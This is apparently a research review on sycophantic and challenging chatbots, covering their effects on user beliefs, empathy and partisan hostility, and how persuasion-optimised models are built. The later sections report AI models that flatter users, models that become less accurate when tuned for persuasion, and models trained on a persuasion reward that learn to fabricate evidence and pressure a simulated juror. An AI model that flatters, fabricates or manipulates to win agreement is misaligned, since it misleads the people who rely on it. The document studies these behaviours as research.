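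Suppose that these are the only two possible rules, that a user considers them equally likely, and that one in ten of the sequences the true rule allows rises by two. The user guesses the narrower rule, and a sycophantic chatbot offers 8-10-12 as another example. That sequence is ten times as probable under the narrower rule, so by Bayes' theorem the user's confidence in that rule rises from 50% to 91%. A second such example raises it to 99%. But the user has learned nothing, because the chatbot chose the examples to fit the guess and would have shown them whichever rule was true. Nine times out of ten, a chatbot that ignored the guess and picked freely from even numbers would have shown a sequence that refutes the narrower rule, such as 14-2-40.

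Batista and Griffiths prove that this kind of agreement leaves people's beliefs unchanged on average. If a user draws a guess h\* from their current beliefs p(h | d₀), where d₀ is the evidence so far, and the chatbot then draws an example d₁ from p(d | h\*), the expected value of the new belief p(h | d₀, d₁) equals p(h | d₀). Of 100 such users, 50 guess each rule. Those who guess the narrower rule all become 91% sure of it. Of the 50 who guess the true rule, five see a sequence that rises by two and also become 91% sure of the narrower rule, while 45 see one that rules it out. The average belief in the narrower rule is therefore 55 × 91% ÷ 100, or 50%, the same as before, but 95 of the 100 users are now surer of their guess.

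The only mistake users make in this analysis is to treat the chatbot's examples as if they came from a neutral source. United Nations University's *the echo chamber in your pocket* describes another formal model with a similar result. In that model, each round of agreement encourages the user to propose a bolder version of the idea, which the chatbot also agrees with.

Batista and Griffiths also tested the idea on 557 people, who made three guesses each. After the first two, GPT-5.1 showed them a new sequence. The groups differed mainly in how the model chose the sequences.

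| How the chatbot chose sequences | People who found the rule | Average change in confidence (points out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| At random from a list of even-number sequences | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the person's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit the person's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No instructions on choosing | 5.9% | +5.4 |

The ordinary chatbot did no better than the one told to confirm guesses. The chatbot that contradicted people did better than the ordinary one, but the difference was barely significant (p = 0.043 on a one-sided test), and its lead over the confirming one could be due to chance. Random sequences worked about twice as well as contradiction. With roughly 100 people in each group, that gap is probably real. However, more people in the random group left before giving a final rating, and those who were struggling may have been the most likely to leave.

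In this game, a challenging model mostly doesn't have the opposite fault to a sycophantic one, because a real counterexample refutes a strict rule no matter why the chatbot chose it. Among people who never found the rule, contradiction lowered confidence by 15.8 points, which was an improvement because they were all wrong. But a counterexample to one guess may be little help in testing the next. The sequence 2-8-14 refutes "rises by two" but still fits "rises by equal steps", so a person can go from one wrong rule to another. A random sequence such as 40-6-18 refutes both rules.

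Most opinions are not strict rules, and there is usually some evidence against even a true claim. A model that presents only opposing evidence can therefore mislead a user, just as one that presents only supporting evidence can. Suppose that ten equally good studies bear on a claim, seven for it and three against, and that each one doubles or halves the odds that it is true. A user who starts out 80% sure and reads all ten should end up about 98% sure. If a model presents only the three studies against the claim, the user drops to 33% and ends up further from the truth, even though all three studies are real.

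A user who knows that the model reports only opposing evidence may be reassured if it cites just three studies. But most users don't know how many studies exist, so a model designed to challenge their views should also describe the evidence it left out.

### When the belief is false

Arguing against a user with facts helps most clearly when the user's belief is wrong. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) studied 2,193 Americans who each described a conspiracy theory they found convincing and why they believed it. A model condensed the belief into one statement, and people rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. In the main version, GPT-4 or GPT-5.2 then argued against the belief using facts that addressed the person's own reasons, and the person rated the statement again. Earlier experiments with this method had reduced belief unusually strongly, and the new ones changed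 one feature at a time to find out why.

The effect held up when the researchers told people in advance that the AI would try to change their minds, and when they presented the conversation as a debate. It also held up when they told the model to inform people without trying to persuade them, when its replies were about half as long, and when people read one tailored message instead of having a conversation. It weakened substantially only when the model had to persuade without evidence or arguments. In the second experiment, some people talked about an unrelated topic, such as firefighters or pets, so the researchers could check that extreme ratings hadn't just drifted back towards the middle.

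These results are encouraging for a tool that is open about its purpose. People still changed their minds when they knew the AI was arguing against them, even though people may discount objections that were requested. When a belief is about what happened, the facts may matter more than why someone is presenting them. The single-message result also weakens one argument for fine-tuning, because if one good reply is enough, the model doesn't have to keep objecting through a long conversation.

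The reductions count as gains in accuracy only because the beliefs were mostly false. The researchers used a classifier to select people who believed in a conspiracy theory, and the model then argued against each person's belief. Costello and colleagues note that some conspiracies are real, and someone who had correctly identified one might have ended up with a less accurate view. Nobody preselects the claims that users bring to a general tool, so a model has to judge whether a claim is false before refuting it.

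The researchers also ran a small pilot with two open-weight models, Llama 3 70B and Llama 2 13B, but excluded it from all analyses, so the experiments don't show whether such models can do the same. If the effect depends on knowing relevant facts about whatever theory a person names, a small model on a laptop might do worse, or invent the facts it lacks.

People may also react differently when values are at stake. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025) involved 336 people and chatbots that argued from a political stance. People with moderate views seemed more open to the chatbot's arguments, while some with more extreme views may have held to them more firmly when it disagreed. This comes from an exploratory reading of the conversations, so it justifies testing for a backlash but is not yet good evidence of one.

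### How much ordinary chatbots already challenge people

The case for a special tool is weaker if ordinary chatbots already pull people away from their first impressions. The evidence above is mixed. Unprompted GPT-4o didn't make political opinions significantly more extreme, but ordinary GPT-5.1 made people more certain of wrong guesses about number rules.

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) reports a much broader test, in which 1,500 people each made ten decisions drawn from a set of 30. The decisions included how much of $3 to send to a stranger, how to divide savings between a safe account and a share fund, and how to estimate a tax bill. After saying which way they were leaning, people either decided straight away or first talked to a chatbot, which was either an ordinary one or one prompted to help them feel confident in their leaning and their reasons. Both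 chatbots used GPT-4o or GPT-5.2.

The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, and on average 62% of the considerations it raised supported the user's leaning. Yet talking to it brought the choices of people with opposite leanings 0.22 standard deviations closer together than having no chat did. On problems with a correct answer, it raised accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations. Conlon and Schwardmann asked 249 researchers for predictions, and 82% expected the chatbot to push people further apart. The more sycophantic version brought people together less, but it didn't leave them further apart than having no chat did.

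The proposed explanation is that people learn something from the chatbot's facts and mostly discount its flattery, as employers discount praise in reference letters because nearly all of them are glowing. This fits the finding that people who used AI at least weekly moved further from their initial leaning than less frequent users. In Batista and Griffiths' number game, people had little evidence besides the sequences, and few would have had experience of how a chatbot picks them, so they probably found it harder to make the same adjustment.

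If people can discount routine praise, they can probably discount routine objections too, though Conlon and Schwardmann didn't test a challenging chatbot. With the ordinary chatbot they tested, choices converged more when it raised a greater share of opposing arguments and stated more objective facts, but not when it asked more questions. This is only a correlation, and convergence is not an improvement in itself, but the result doesn't support the idea that questions alone are enough to make choices converge.

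In these results, over a third of the considerations an ordinary chatbot raises already support the other side, so a challenging model has to do better than an ordinary chatbot, not just a flattering one.

### Which style people choose

In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 people discussed a personal problem with three versions of GPT-4o, for three turns each. One version agreed with them, one was neutral, and one questioned their views and offered counterarguments. To create the third version, the researchers inserted a hidden exchange in which a user asks the model to point out flaws and contradictions in their reasoning. Participants saw the versions only as Models A, B and C, then picked the one they most wanted to continue with.

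Most people (54.6%) chose the sycophantic version. The paper's test statistic implies that the other two got about 25% and 20%, but doesn't show which got which share, so at least about a fifth of people chose the challenging version. Those who picked the sycophantic version were more likely to say it understood them best and was easy to talk to, while those who picked the challenging one were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice. People were about equally likely to say their choice gave the most useful advice, whichever version they picked.

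Two differences between the studies may explain the apparent conflict between the reference to objectivity and Rathje's finding that people see disagreeable chatbots as biased. Ibrahim and colleagues' figures on reasons come from people who had already chosen that version, whereas Rathje's participants had no choice of chatbot. The topics also differed. Someone who asks whether to quit a job may well want an outside view, while someone asked to defend their position on abortion may treat the same behaviour as partisan.

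Three of the five studies by Ibrahim and colleagues help explain why agreement is attractive. In the first, people said they wanted understanding and recognition much more from friends and family than from AI. In the second, a sycophantic model gave people more of both than a neutral one did, but the two did not differ significantly in practical advice or new perspectives. In the third, people who had just talked to the sycophantic model expected that a friend, partner or relative would take slightly more effort to understand them. They were also more likely to feel they had discussed the problem enough.

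Other studies also found that people like being validated. In experiments by Myra Cheng and colleagues, which Iyer also describes, people rated sycophantic answers as better and more trustworthy, even though the answers made them less willing to repair a conflict. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) cites a finding by Sharma and colleagues that users give higher ratings to conversations that could lead them towards false beliefs, or towards actions that conflict with their values, than to a baseline helpful assistant. People are also used to AI models agreeing with them, since Stanford University (2026) reports that models endorsed users' positions on general advice and interpersonal dilemmas 49% more often than humans did.

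People seem to want only a limited amount of flattery. Conlon and Schwardmann asked people whether they would like to use the same chatbot again, with a small chance that their answer would count. People found the more sycophantic version less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. They were also slightly less keen to use it again, although this difference was only marginally significant.

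### The gap between accuracy and approval

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini: the ordinary model, a mildly sycophantic version, a strongly sycophantic version, and an "objective" version. They instructed the objective version to judge claims on their merits, point out faulty reasoning, and hold its position unless the user gave new evidence or a good reason to change it. They also told it to be respectful, so it was closer to a good challenging model than to a devil's advocate that opposes everything.

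They first tested how often each version ended with the right answer after a simulated user repeatedly pressed it to accept a wrong or different one. Then 200 people each talked with one of the versions about three policies: stronger moderation of social media, a four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics.

| Version | Correct after pressure | Discussions after which the user's opinion was stronger | Discussions after which confidence was lower |
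|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 81.9% | 19.0% | 13.9% |
| Ordinary | 59.6% | 28.3% | 3.6% |
| Mildly sycophantic | 44.7% | 28.0% | 7.0% |
| Strongly sycophantic | 8.7% | 26.4% | 9.7% |

Without pressure, all four versions scored about the same on a general knowledge test, so the differences in the first column come from giving in rather than from differences in knowledge. But people liked the objective version least, giving it an average of 3.76 for satisfaction and 3.73 for trust on a five-point scale, compared with 4.41 and 4.26 for the ordinary model. They also rated it less respectful than all the others, despite its instructions. The two sycophantic versions scored no higher than the ordinary model, which again suggests that ordinary models already flatter people about as much as people want.

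The researchers measured accuracy with factual questions and approval in discussions of policy, and nobody rated a version after seeing it get something right or wrong, so the results don't show that people prefer wrong answers. The researchers also didn't vary tone separately from agreement, so people may have disliked the objective version's tone more than its objections.

The effects on opinion were modest. People changed their ratings in about 37% of discussions, with no significant difference between versions. They were more likely to lose confidence after talking to the objective version than to the ordinary one, but the overall difference between versions was not quite significant after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.056). These policies have no agreed answer, so the lost confidence may or may not have been an improvement.

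In a separate experiment, 198 people did a task that the researchers could score. They drafted two emails, such as a complaint about noisy neighbours, got feedback from one of the versions and revised their drafts. People with the objective version added about 15 words on average, compared with seven for those with the mildly sycophantic one, but the emails improved by about the same amount in every group. The task may have been too easy to show a difference in quality.

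### Using a challenging model for weeks

People's first impressions of a challenging model may be a poor guide to how they feel once they get used to it. The longest experiment covered here is the fourth study by Ibrahim and colleagues, which followed 1,364 Americans for three weeks. Participants in three groups had 12 conversations with the version of GPT-4o assigned to their group (sycophantic, neutral or challenging), and a fourth group had none. The suggested topics involved doubtful choices, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, where the model's agreement could do harm.

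People who used the challenging version consistently felt less understood than those who used the sycophantic one. They found the conversations less helpful, felt less good afterwards and were less inclined to follow the advice. They were also less certain of their views, which could be a benefit given the topics. But this comparison is with the sycophantic version, whose users were no more certain than those of the neutral one. The study doesn't establish whether anyone's choices were wiser.

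Being challenged doesn't seem to have done people lasting emotional harm. Over the three weeks, the sycophantic version was no better for their emotional well-being than the neutral or the challenging one. Compared with the neutral version, the sycophantic one left people less satisfied with their real-world social interactions (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale) and led them to see the AI as nearly as good a source of personal advice as close friends and family.

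Supporters of challenging models hope these models will make people more willing to admit they might be wrong, which psychologists call intellectual humility. Ibrahim and colleagues measured it before and after the three weeks and found practically no difference between the sycophantic and neutral groups (d = 0.01 standard deviations). This suggests that three weeks of flattery doesn't reduce humility, but it isn't evidence that being challenged increases it.

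Most people kept using the challenging version. About 84% of those in the three chatbot groups completed all 12 conversations, with no significant difference between the groups. However, they were paid to take part and received a $10 bonus for finishing. This shows that people will tolerate regular challenge for a modest reward, but it is unclear how many would come back without one.

A company that depends on satisfied customers has little reason to build a model that only a fifth or a quarter of them would choose. A volunteer can publish an open-weight model for far fewer users. But people who take the trouble to install a model that argues with them are probably more open to criticism than most, so they may need it least.

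## Effects on empathy and views of opponents

People can become less sure of an opinion and still despise those who hold the opposite one. Some supporters of models that challenge users hope the models will reduce this contempt too. Hopkins, for example, hoped that the Steelman chatbot would give people more empathetic opinions. The evidence comes from prompted models, nearly all of them proprietary, and the findings depend heavily on what researchers mean by empathy.

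### Kinds of empathy and polarization

Cognitive empathy, or perspective-taking, is understanding how things look to another person, while empathic concern is an emotional response to what that person feels. Cognitive empathy can be momentary, such as how well someone follows an opponent's reasoning during an argument, or a lasting habit of considering other people's points of view. Researchers usually ask people to rate themselves on both, so a high score may only mean that people think they understand others.

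Affective polarization is the extent to which people like their own side more than the other. Researchers often ask people how warmly they feel towards each party, from 0 to 100, and subtract one answer from the other. Someone who gives their own party 80 and the other party 20 scores 60. The score falls to 50 if they rate the other party ten points higher, but also if they rate their own party ten points lower, which has little to do with empathy. Issue polarization is how far apart people's opinions are, and it can change while their feelings stay the same.

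The two kinds of empathy may even have opposite effects on polarization. For *Empathic Concern and Perspective-Taking Have Opposite Effects on Affective Polarization*, Gillissen, Rooduijn and Schumacher (2024) surveyed 1,258 Dutch voters. Those with more empathic concern liked their favourite party more and other parties less, as in earlier American research, while those who more often took other people's perspectives were less polarized. One possible reason is that people feel concern mainly for their own side. The researchers measured habits that people already had, so despite the word "effects" in the title, the results don't show what would happen if a chatbot changed those habits.

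### Who should argue the other side

In 2026, researchers at Saarland University in Germany tested whether it matters if the person or the AI makes the opposing case. They asked 527 American Democrats and Republicans to argue about a contested political issue, and invited them back two weeks later to argue about another. Some people defended their own view and others argued against it. Most did this in a conversation with GPT-5.1, which took the opposite side. The other 58 wrote an essay alone.

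GPT-5.1 behaved much like a challenging model when people defended their own view. When they argued against that view, they had to make their opponents' case while GPT-5.1 defended what they believed.

A typical conversation lasted about 16 minutes. GPT-5.1 played an outspoken acquaintance at a party and opened with a provocative remark. It kept trying to win in the debate version, while in the discussion version it looked for common ground but didn't have to concede. It also offered some people £1 for changing its mind or pointing out its blind spots, but the money made no difference.

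The table gives the main results in standard deviations (d), where researchers conventionally call 0.2 a small difference and 0.5 a medium one.

| Measure | Person defended own view, AI opposed it | Person argued against own view, AI defended it |
|---|---|---|
| Affective polarization straight afterwards | fell by 0.21 more | fell less |
| Momentary cognitive empathy, compared with writing an essay | 0.74 higher | 0.53 lower |
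| Lasting cognitive empathy between the sessions | no rise | rose by 0.17 |
| Lasting cognitive empathy over the whole study | no net gain | no net gain |

People who defended their own view heard a clear case for the other side over several rounds, while those who argued against their own view heard a fluent AI confirm it. The researchers think this confirmation discouraged the second group from reconsidering, whereas the essay writers had nobody to reassure them. For people arguing against their own view, discussion tended to work better than debate, perhaps because the AI argued for their real opinion less forcefully. The style made little difference for people defending their own view.

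The AI reduced hostility mainly by means other than changing people's opinions on the issue. In the researchers' analysis, opinion change could explain only 15% of the advantage of defending one's own view.

The comparisons with an essay are imprecise. If about half of the 58 essay writers argued each side, each comparison includes only about 29 of them, and the true differences could be roughly 0.4 larger or smaller. Also, 17% of the people told to argue against their own view with the AI did not do so, which probably weakened the results for that condition.

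The later rise in lasting empathy is even weaker evidence, because the researchers found it in an exploratory analysis and a third of the participants didn't return for the second session. The rise may have occurred because people keep thinking about arguments they had to make themselves after they have forgotten the AI's. One comparison also showed lower support for democratic norms, but 44% of people had started with the highest possible score, so a fall was much easier to detect than a rise.

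For a tool meant to improve understanding during the conversation, these results favour having the model make the opposing case and the user answer it. A developer may prefer users to do the steelmanning themselves, in the hope that it becomes a lasting habit. The model should then at least not defend the user's real opinion while they do it. It could wait until the user has finished and then add what people on the other side would say, but the experiment didn't test this.

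### A model that speaks for opponents

A model can also play a typical opponent and let the user ask questions. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity*, Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues (2026) tried this in five studies with 3,960 American partisans. They prompted models such as GPT-4o to answer as a typical member of the other party, without scripting the models' opinions. This is close to what an ideological Turing test requires. In one study, the researchers compared the chatbots' opinions with those of real partisans.

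In that study, Republicans mildly favoured environmentally friendly products, averaging 3.73 on a scale from 1 to 5, but Democrats thought the average Republican opposed them. The Republican chatbot scored 3.08, which understated Republicans' support but was closer to the truth than the Democrats' guesses. After a ten-minute conversation, people's estimates of the other party were 0.39 points more accurate on average, and they felt 4.3 points warmer towards it on the 100-point scale. Democrats improved more than Republicans, who had been less wrong to begin with. A user who already had an accurate view of opponents could have come away from the same chatbot with a less accurate one.

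That study had no control group, but a later one did. Democrats who had talked to a Republican chatbot rated their warmth toward Republicans at an average of 29 out of 100, compared with 17 among those who had discussed cats and dogs with a chatbot or played Space Invaders. The difference is big, although 29 is still cold. In another study, a five-minute conversation raised warmth by almost ten points at first, but a week later the increase was only one point, which could be due to chance. A different statistical method found a small remaining effect.

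People were also more willing to meet a real opponent afterwards. The researchers offered them a choice between talking to one for three minutes and spending three minutes thinking about their own death. Of those who had talked to the opposing party's chatbot, 67% chose the conversation, compared with 61% of those who had talked about cats and dogs.

The information in the conversations seems to have mattered more than their friendliness. In another model's ratings of the transcripts, the opposing party's chatbots differed from the cats-and-dogs ones mostly in how often they contradicted stereotypes. People whose beliefs about the other party became more accurate also warmed to it more. Accurate information can therefore probably improve people's feelings when they have imagined their opponents to be worse than they are. It may not help when opponents really hold a view the user finds repugnant.

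Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026), in *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, varied a chatbot's party and its opinion independently. GPT-4.1 talked to 1,983 Americans as a supporter of either their own party or the other one, and either agreed or disagreed with them on an issue they had chosen. The researchers compared the other versions with the chatbot that shared the person's party and agreed with them.

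An opponent who agreed lowered affective polarization by 5.3 points, mostly because people felt 4.3 points warmer towards the other party. An ally who disagreed lowered it by 3.1 points, mainly because people felt 2.3 points cooler towards their own party. People can cool towards their own party without understanding their opponents any better, so researchers who report only the difference between the two ratings may mistake disappointment with one party for empathy with the other. An opponent who disagreed also seemed to lower polarization, but this effect disappeared when the researchers looked only at people who had correctly identified the chatbot's position.

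People's own opinions didn't become significantly more or less extreme, and nearly all the effects had disappeared after a month. The most effective version, in which the model played an opponent who agreed with the user, would also make a poor tool. A model that always did this would be sycophantic and could give a false picture of what opponents think.

These effects come from single short conversations, so repeated use might have a larger effect. The three-week study of sycophantic and challenging models doesn't settle this, because its suggested topics were about personal choices.

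### Help with talking to real opponents

A model can also help people who disagree talk to each other. The best-known experiment on this used GPT-3 in October 2022, so it is now mainly of historical interest. In *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence for Democratic Discourse*, Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023) paired people who disagreed about American gun laws and had them chat online. In some pairs, GPT-3 repeatedly offered one person three rewordings of a message they were about to send. One restated the partner's point, one acknowledged that the partner's view was legitimate, and one was more polite. People accepted about two-thirds of the offers.

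Among the 1,574 participants, the partners of those who received this help benefited most. When the helper offered rewordings at least once, partners rated the conversation about four percentage points higher on questions such as whether they felt understood. They also scored 2.5 points higher on democratic reciprocity, a willingness to listen to political opponents and respect their right to their views. This gain grew to about six points in conversations with four or more offers.

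People who received the suggestions didn't feel more understood themselves, but their reciprocity rose by a similar amount. The suggestions had no detectable effect on opinions about gun policy. The researchers found no lasting effects when they contacted people again almost three months later.

*AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* treats the experiment as evidence that AI can improve how citizens communicate without influencing what they believe. This is a fair reading of the immediate results. However, partners felt understood partly because of GPT-3's summaries of their views. The people who sent these summaries had read and approved them, but the experiment didn't test whether they could have explained their partners' views unaided.

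Later work has a similar gap. *Promoting Constructive Deliberation* (Kambhatla, Lease and Rajadesingan, 2024) used GPT-4 to rewrite hostile or blunt Reddit replies with techniques such as hedging, thanking the other person and naming shared beliefs. Readers found the rewritten replies more open to the opposing view, although the original writers' attitudes hadn't changed.

Still, this approach has an advantage over a model that plays the opponent, because the user hears the opposing case from a person who believes it, as Mill wanted, and who can correct the user's misunderstandings.

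### Advice about personal conflicts

Understanding an opponent matters at least as much in a quarrel with a friend or relative. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments on such conflicts, with 2,405 people. In two, participants imagined themselves in a dilemma from a Reddit forum whose readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either affirmed or criticised the writer's behaviour. In the third, 800 people talked to GPT-4o about a conflict from their own lives.

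After these live conversations, people whose behaviour the model had affirmed rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale. They were also about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the imagined dilemmas. When people wrote to the other person, 50% of those the model had affirmed apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those it had criticised. A friendlier tone didn't change these effects, so to reduce them a developer would have to change what the model says about the conflict.

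But the experiment compared flattery with criticism, not with balanced advice. According to Cheng and colleagues' 2025 preprint, the researchers told GPT-4o to treat the user's behaviour in the live conversations either as justified or as unjustified and morally unacceptable, whatever the user described. They had no neutral version because people often took neutral replies as approval. The results therefore can't show how much of the difference came from the affirming model discouraging repair and how much from the critical one encouraging it. Some of the remorse in the live conversations may also have been undeserved, since the researchers had asked for conflicts in which either person might have a case.

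Cheng and colleagues found that affirming replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider how that person saw the situation. This may explain why people became less willing to make peace. But the finding describes the model's replies, not what users understood, and the study didn't measure empathy. People can apologise because a model told them they were wrong, without knowing why the other person was hurt.

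### Whether understanding a view is empathy for its holders

Understanding a position is different from having empathy for the people who hold it, though it can lead to empathy. Kim's participants felt less warmly towards their own party without necessarily understanding the other one any better. Someone could also write a strong case for office work and still think that managers who want everyone back are petty tyrants. The Saarland results link understanding and empathy more closely, since people who heard the AI's opposing case reported more cognitive empathy and became less hostile. But they rated their own understanding, and the experiment didn't check those ratings against what real opponents think.

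Trying to see the world as an opponent does can even make people less open to the opponent's view. Stanford Graduate School of Business describes experiments in which people had to argue for a view they opposed, which can change minds. When they first imagined being someone who held that view, they became less receptive to it, particularly if that person's values differed from their own. They seem to have produced the arguments such a person would give, which clashed with their own values.

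The two standards for stating an opposing view therefore conflict. A steelman based on the user's own values is probably more likely to change the user's mind, but a statement based on the opponents' values describes them more accurately. This is another reason for a model to identify which of the two it is providing.

People can also learn only so much about opponents by imagining them. A 2018 paper by the psychologists Tal Eyal, Mary Steffel and Nicholas Epley, which *ASIDE* (2026) cites, concludes that accurate understanding requires "getting perspective, not taking perspective". A model's description of opponents can correct a user's worst mistakes, as the Republican chatbot did, but it is still a guess about people whom the user could ask. The best use of such a tool may therefore be to prepare someone for a conversation with a real opponent.

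*Can Generative AI help people navigate Radical Moral Disagreements?* (Hohnen-Ford, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes CONSIDER, a prototype open-weight tool with that purpose. It runs on Llama 3 with prompts and no fine-tuning, and was partly funded by the Cosmos Institute and FIRE. CONSIDER first asks users what they believe about an issue such as abortion, why, and how strongly, and lets them correct its summary. A separate instance then writes a profile of an opponent, including the commitments this person would never give up. Another instance argues from that profile, so the opposing view is less likely to drift towards the user's wording. Afterwards, the software shows users where the two sides agreed, where they differed, and how willing the user was to admit uncertainty.

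Sixteen experts tried CONSIDER in February 2026 and discussed its risks with the researchers. Users might try to win the conversation, or come to prefer it to arguing with people because people can judge them. Lira Luttges and colleagues found that talking to a chatbot made people more willing to meet a real opponent, at least immediately afterwards, which is mildly reassuring about the second risk. Nobody has yet tested whether CONSIDER achieves its aims.

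Hohnen-Ford and colleagues want people to understand their own values and see exactly where a coherent opponent would reject those values. Their aims don't include making users' views more moderate. A conversation could achieve those aims and still leave the user as hostile as before, or more hostile if they discover that the disagreement is about values rather than facts.

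## How a model trained to argue becomes a tool of persuasion

A model that challenges people for their own benefit works much like one that changes their minds for somebody else's. Both search for the strongest case against what a person believes, and they differ mainly in what the developer rewards.

A reward for persuasion can be the same whether the model moves a user toward the truth or away from it. Suppose a model lowers a user's confidence in a claim from 70% to 50%, and the reward is 20 points for the 20-point change. The user's squared error, the score used earlier to judge lost certainty, rises from 0.09 to 0.25 if the claim is true and falls from 0.49 to 0.25 if it is false. The reward is 20 points in both cases.

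Let p₀ and p₁ be the user's confidence before and after the conversation, and let t be 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one. A developer could then choose between

persuasion reward = p₀ − p₁

accuracy reward = (p₀ − t)² − (p₁ − t)²

In the example, the accuracy reward is −0.16 for the true claim and +0.24 for the false one.

Persuasion is also much easier to reward than accuracy. The developer only has to ask users how confident they are before and after talking to the model, whereas rewarding accuracy requires someone to know whether each claim is true. Nobody knows that for many of the opinions people would bring to such a tool.

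The goal set in a prompt matters in the same way. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) found that models can talk people into conspiracy theories as well as out of them. Telling the model to give only accurate information made it far less effective at promoting conspiracies, and the proprietary GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote them.

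### What makes a model more persuasive

The largest study of the question is *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues), which *Science* published in December 2025. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults each talked to one of 19 models, some open-weight and some proprietary. In each conversation, the model argued for a set position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with that position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted two to ten turns. The researchers then compared the final ratings with those of a control group who had no persuasive conversation.

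The researchers tried two ways of making models more persuasive. In the first, supervised fine-tuning, they trained open models to imitate conversations drawn from the 9,000 most persuasive in the first experiment. In the second, they used 56,283 more conversations to train a reward model, a version of GPT-4o that predicted how much a reply would shift the user's opinion. The persuading model then wrote at least 12 candidate replies at each turn, and the user saw only the one predicted to be most persuasive. This selection doesn't change the persuading model's weights, so it works with proprietary models too.

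| | Open models (Llama 3.1 8B and 405B) | Proprietary models |
|---|---|---|
| Opinion shift without persuasion training | 7.3 points | 9.8 points |
| Added by supervised fine-tuning | 0.26 (not significant) | not tested |
| Added by reward-model selection | 2.32 | 0.63 |

Imitating successful conversations therefore added little or nothing, while choosing among candidate replies helped the open models substantially. Choosing may have helped the proprietary models less because their candidates were more alike, so the reward model had less to choose from.

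The study reports that training increased persuasiveness by as much as 51%. This relative increase seems to compare the smaller Llama with and without the reward model. In Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 preprint, that model's effect rose from about 6 points to about 9. The average gain for the two open models was about 32%, or 2.32 points on top of 7.3.

With the reward model, the small Llama persuaded people at least as well as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Hackenburg concludes in the University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* that very small, widely available models can be fine-tuned to match huge proprietary ones. That is true of the whole system, but the small model needed a scorer built on GPT-4o at every turn. A hobbyist who only fine-tuned the small model on persuasive conversations would probably have gained very little.

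### Why accuracy fell

Much of the models' persuasive effect came from facts, or claims that looked like facts. Hackenburg and colleagues gave the models one of eight prompts. The one that asked for facts and evidence shifted opinions by 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 for a prompt that only said to be as persuasive as possible. Storytelling and appeals to the user's moral values were less persuasive, and tailoring the arguments to the individual added only 0.43 points. Across the eight prompts, each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with a further shift of about 0.30 points.

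The researchers checked 466,769 of these claims, using a model with web search whose ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. They found that 81% were accurate, but the methods that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made over 25 checkable claims per conversation when given the facts-and-evidence prompt, of which 62% were accurate, compared with 78% under other prompts. The reward model lowered the open models' accuracy by 2.22 percentage points, while supervised fine-tuning raised it by 4.89 points without making the models significantly more persuasive.

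False claims don't seem to have been more persuasive than true ones. When the researchers told the larger Llama to use fabricated information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. The UK AI Security Institute, where several of the researchers work, suggests in *How do AI models persuade?* that a model that keeps adding claims may run out of reliable facts and start using weaker ones.

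Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated that a system combining all the most persuasive settings would shift opinions by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 points among people who initially disagreed. About 30% of its claims would be inaccurate. The 26.1-point figure is more relevant here because a challenging model is designed to argue with people who disagree with it.

Rewarding a model for persuasion pushes it away from making useful objections. A useful objection attacks the claim that the user's position most depends on, and the user can examine it. The reward instead encourages the model to give 25 facts in a nine-minute conversation, which is more than anyone can check in that time.

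### Training the weights to persuade

The reward model in that study only chose between replies. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) used a persuasion reward to change the weights of two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B. The models played prosecutors in historical trials from London's Old Bailey, with a fixed list of evidence for each case. Another model played the juror and reported its probability of convicting. The prosecutor's reward was almost entirely the rise in that probability, which is the persuasion reward from the example.

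After 100 rounds of training against a juror who started at a probability of 10%, Qwen3-4B raised that probability by 86 points on average, up from 49 before training. The models also learned to make things up, going from about one fabricated claim per case to more than six. They pressed the juror harder, with lines such as "I urge you to update your belief". They also fabricated more when selling a house and giving nutrition advice, which they hadn't been trained to do.

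Some of this was probably not deliberate. When the researchers made up claims and asked the models whether they were true, the trained models were worse at spotting the inventions than the untrained ones. They did worse still when asked in the middle of the trial. The training seems to have made the models less able to judge the evidence, as well as less likely to stick to it.

Several remedies failed or helped only for a while. Listing the forbidden tactics in the prompt and first training on honest examples reduced them at the start, but the models soon returned to them if they were still rewarded only for persuasion. A model trained to detect fabrications became almost perfect at detection but used about as many forbidden tactics as before. Subtracting points for each forbidden tactic worked better, cutting their number by more than half. Combining this penalty with honest examples from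 a stronger model cut the number by 72% for the smaller Qwen and 60% for the larger. These models were less persuasive than those trained without a penalty. The penalties also reduced coercion more than distortion.

The juror was a model, so these results don't show that the same lies would work on people. Fabrication was associated with larger shifts in the juror's belief, but Hackenburg and colleagues found no such advantage with human participants. This difference is a particular danger for developers who train on simulated users because real ones are expensive. Their model may learn to lie because lying works on the simulated users, then keep lying to real people even if that doesn't make it more persuasive.

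### Where persuasion becomes manipulation

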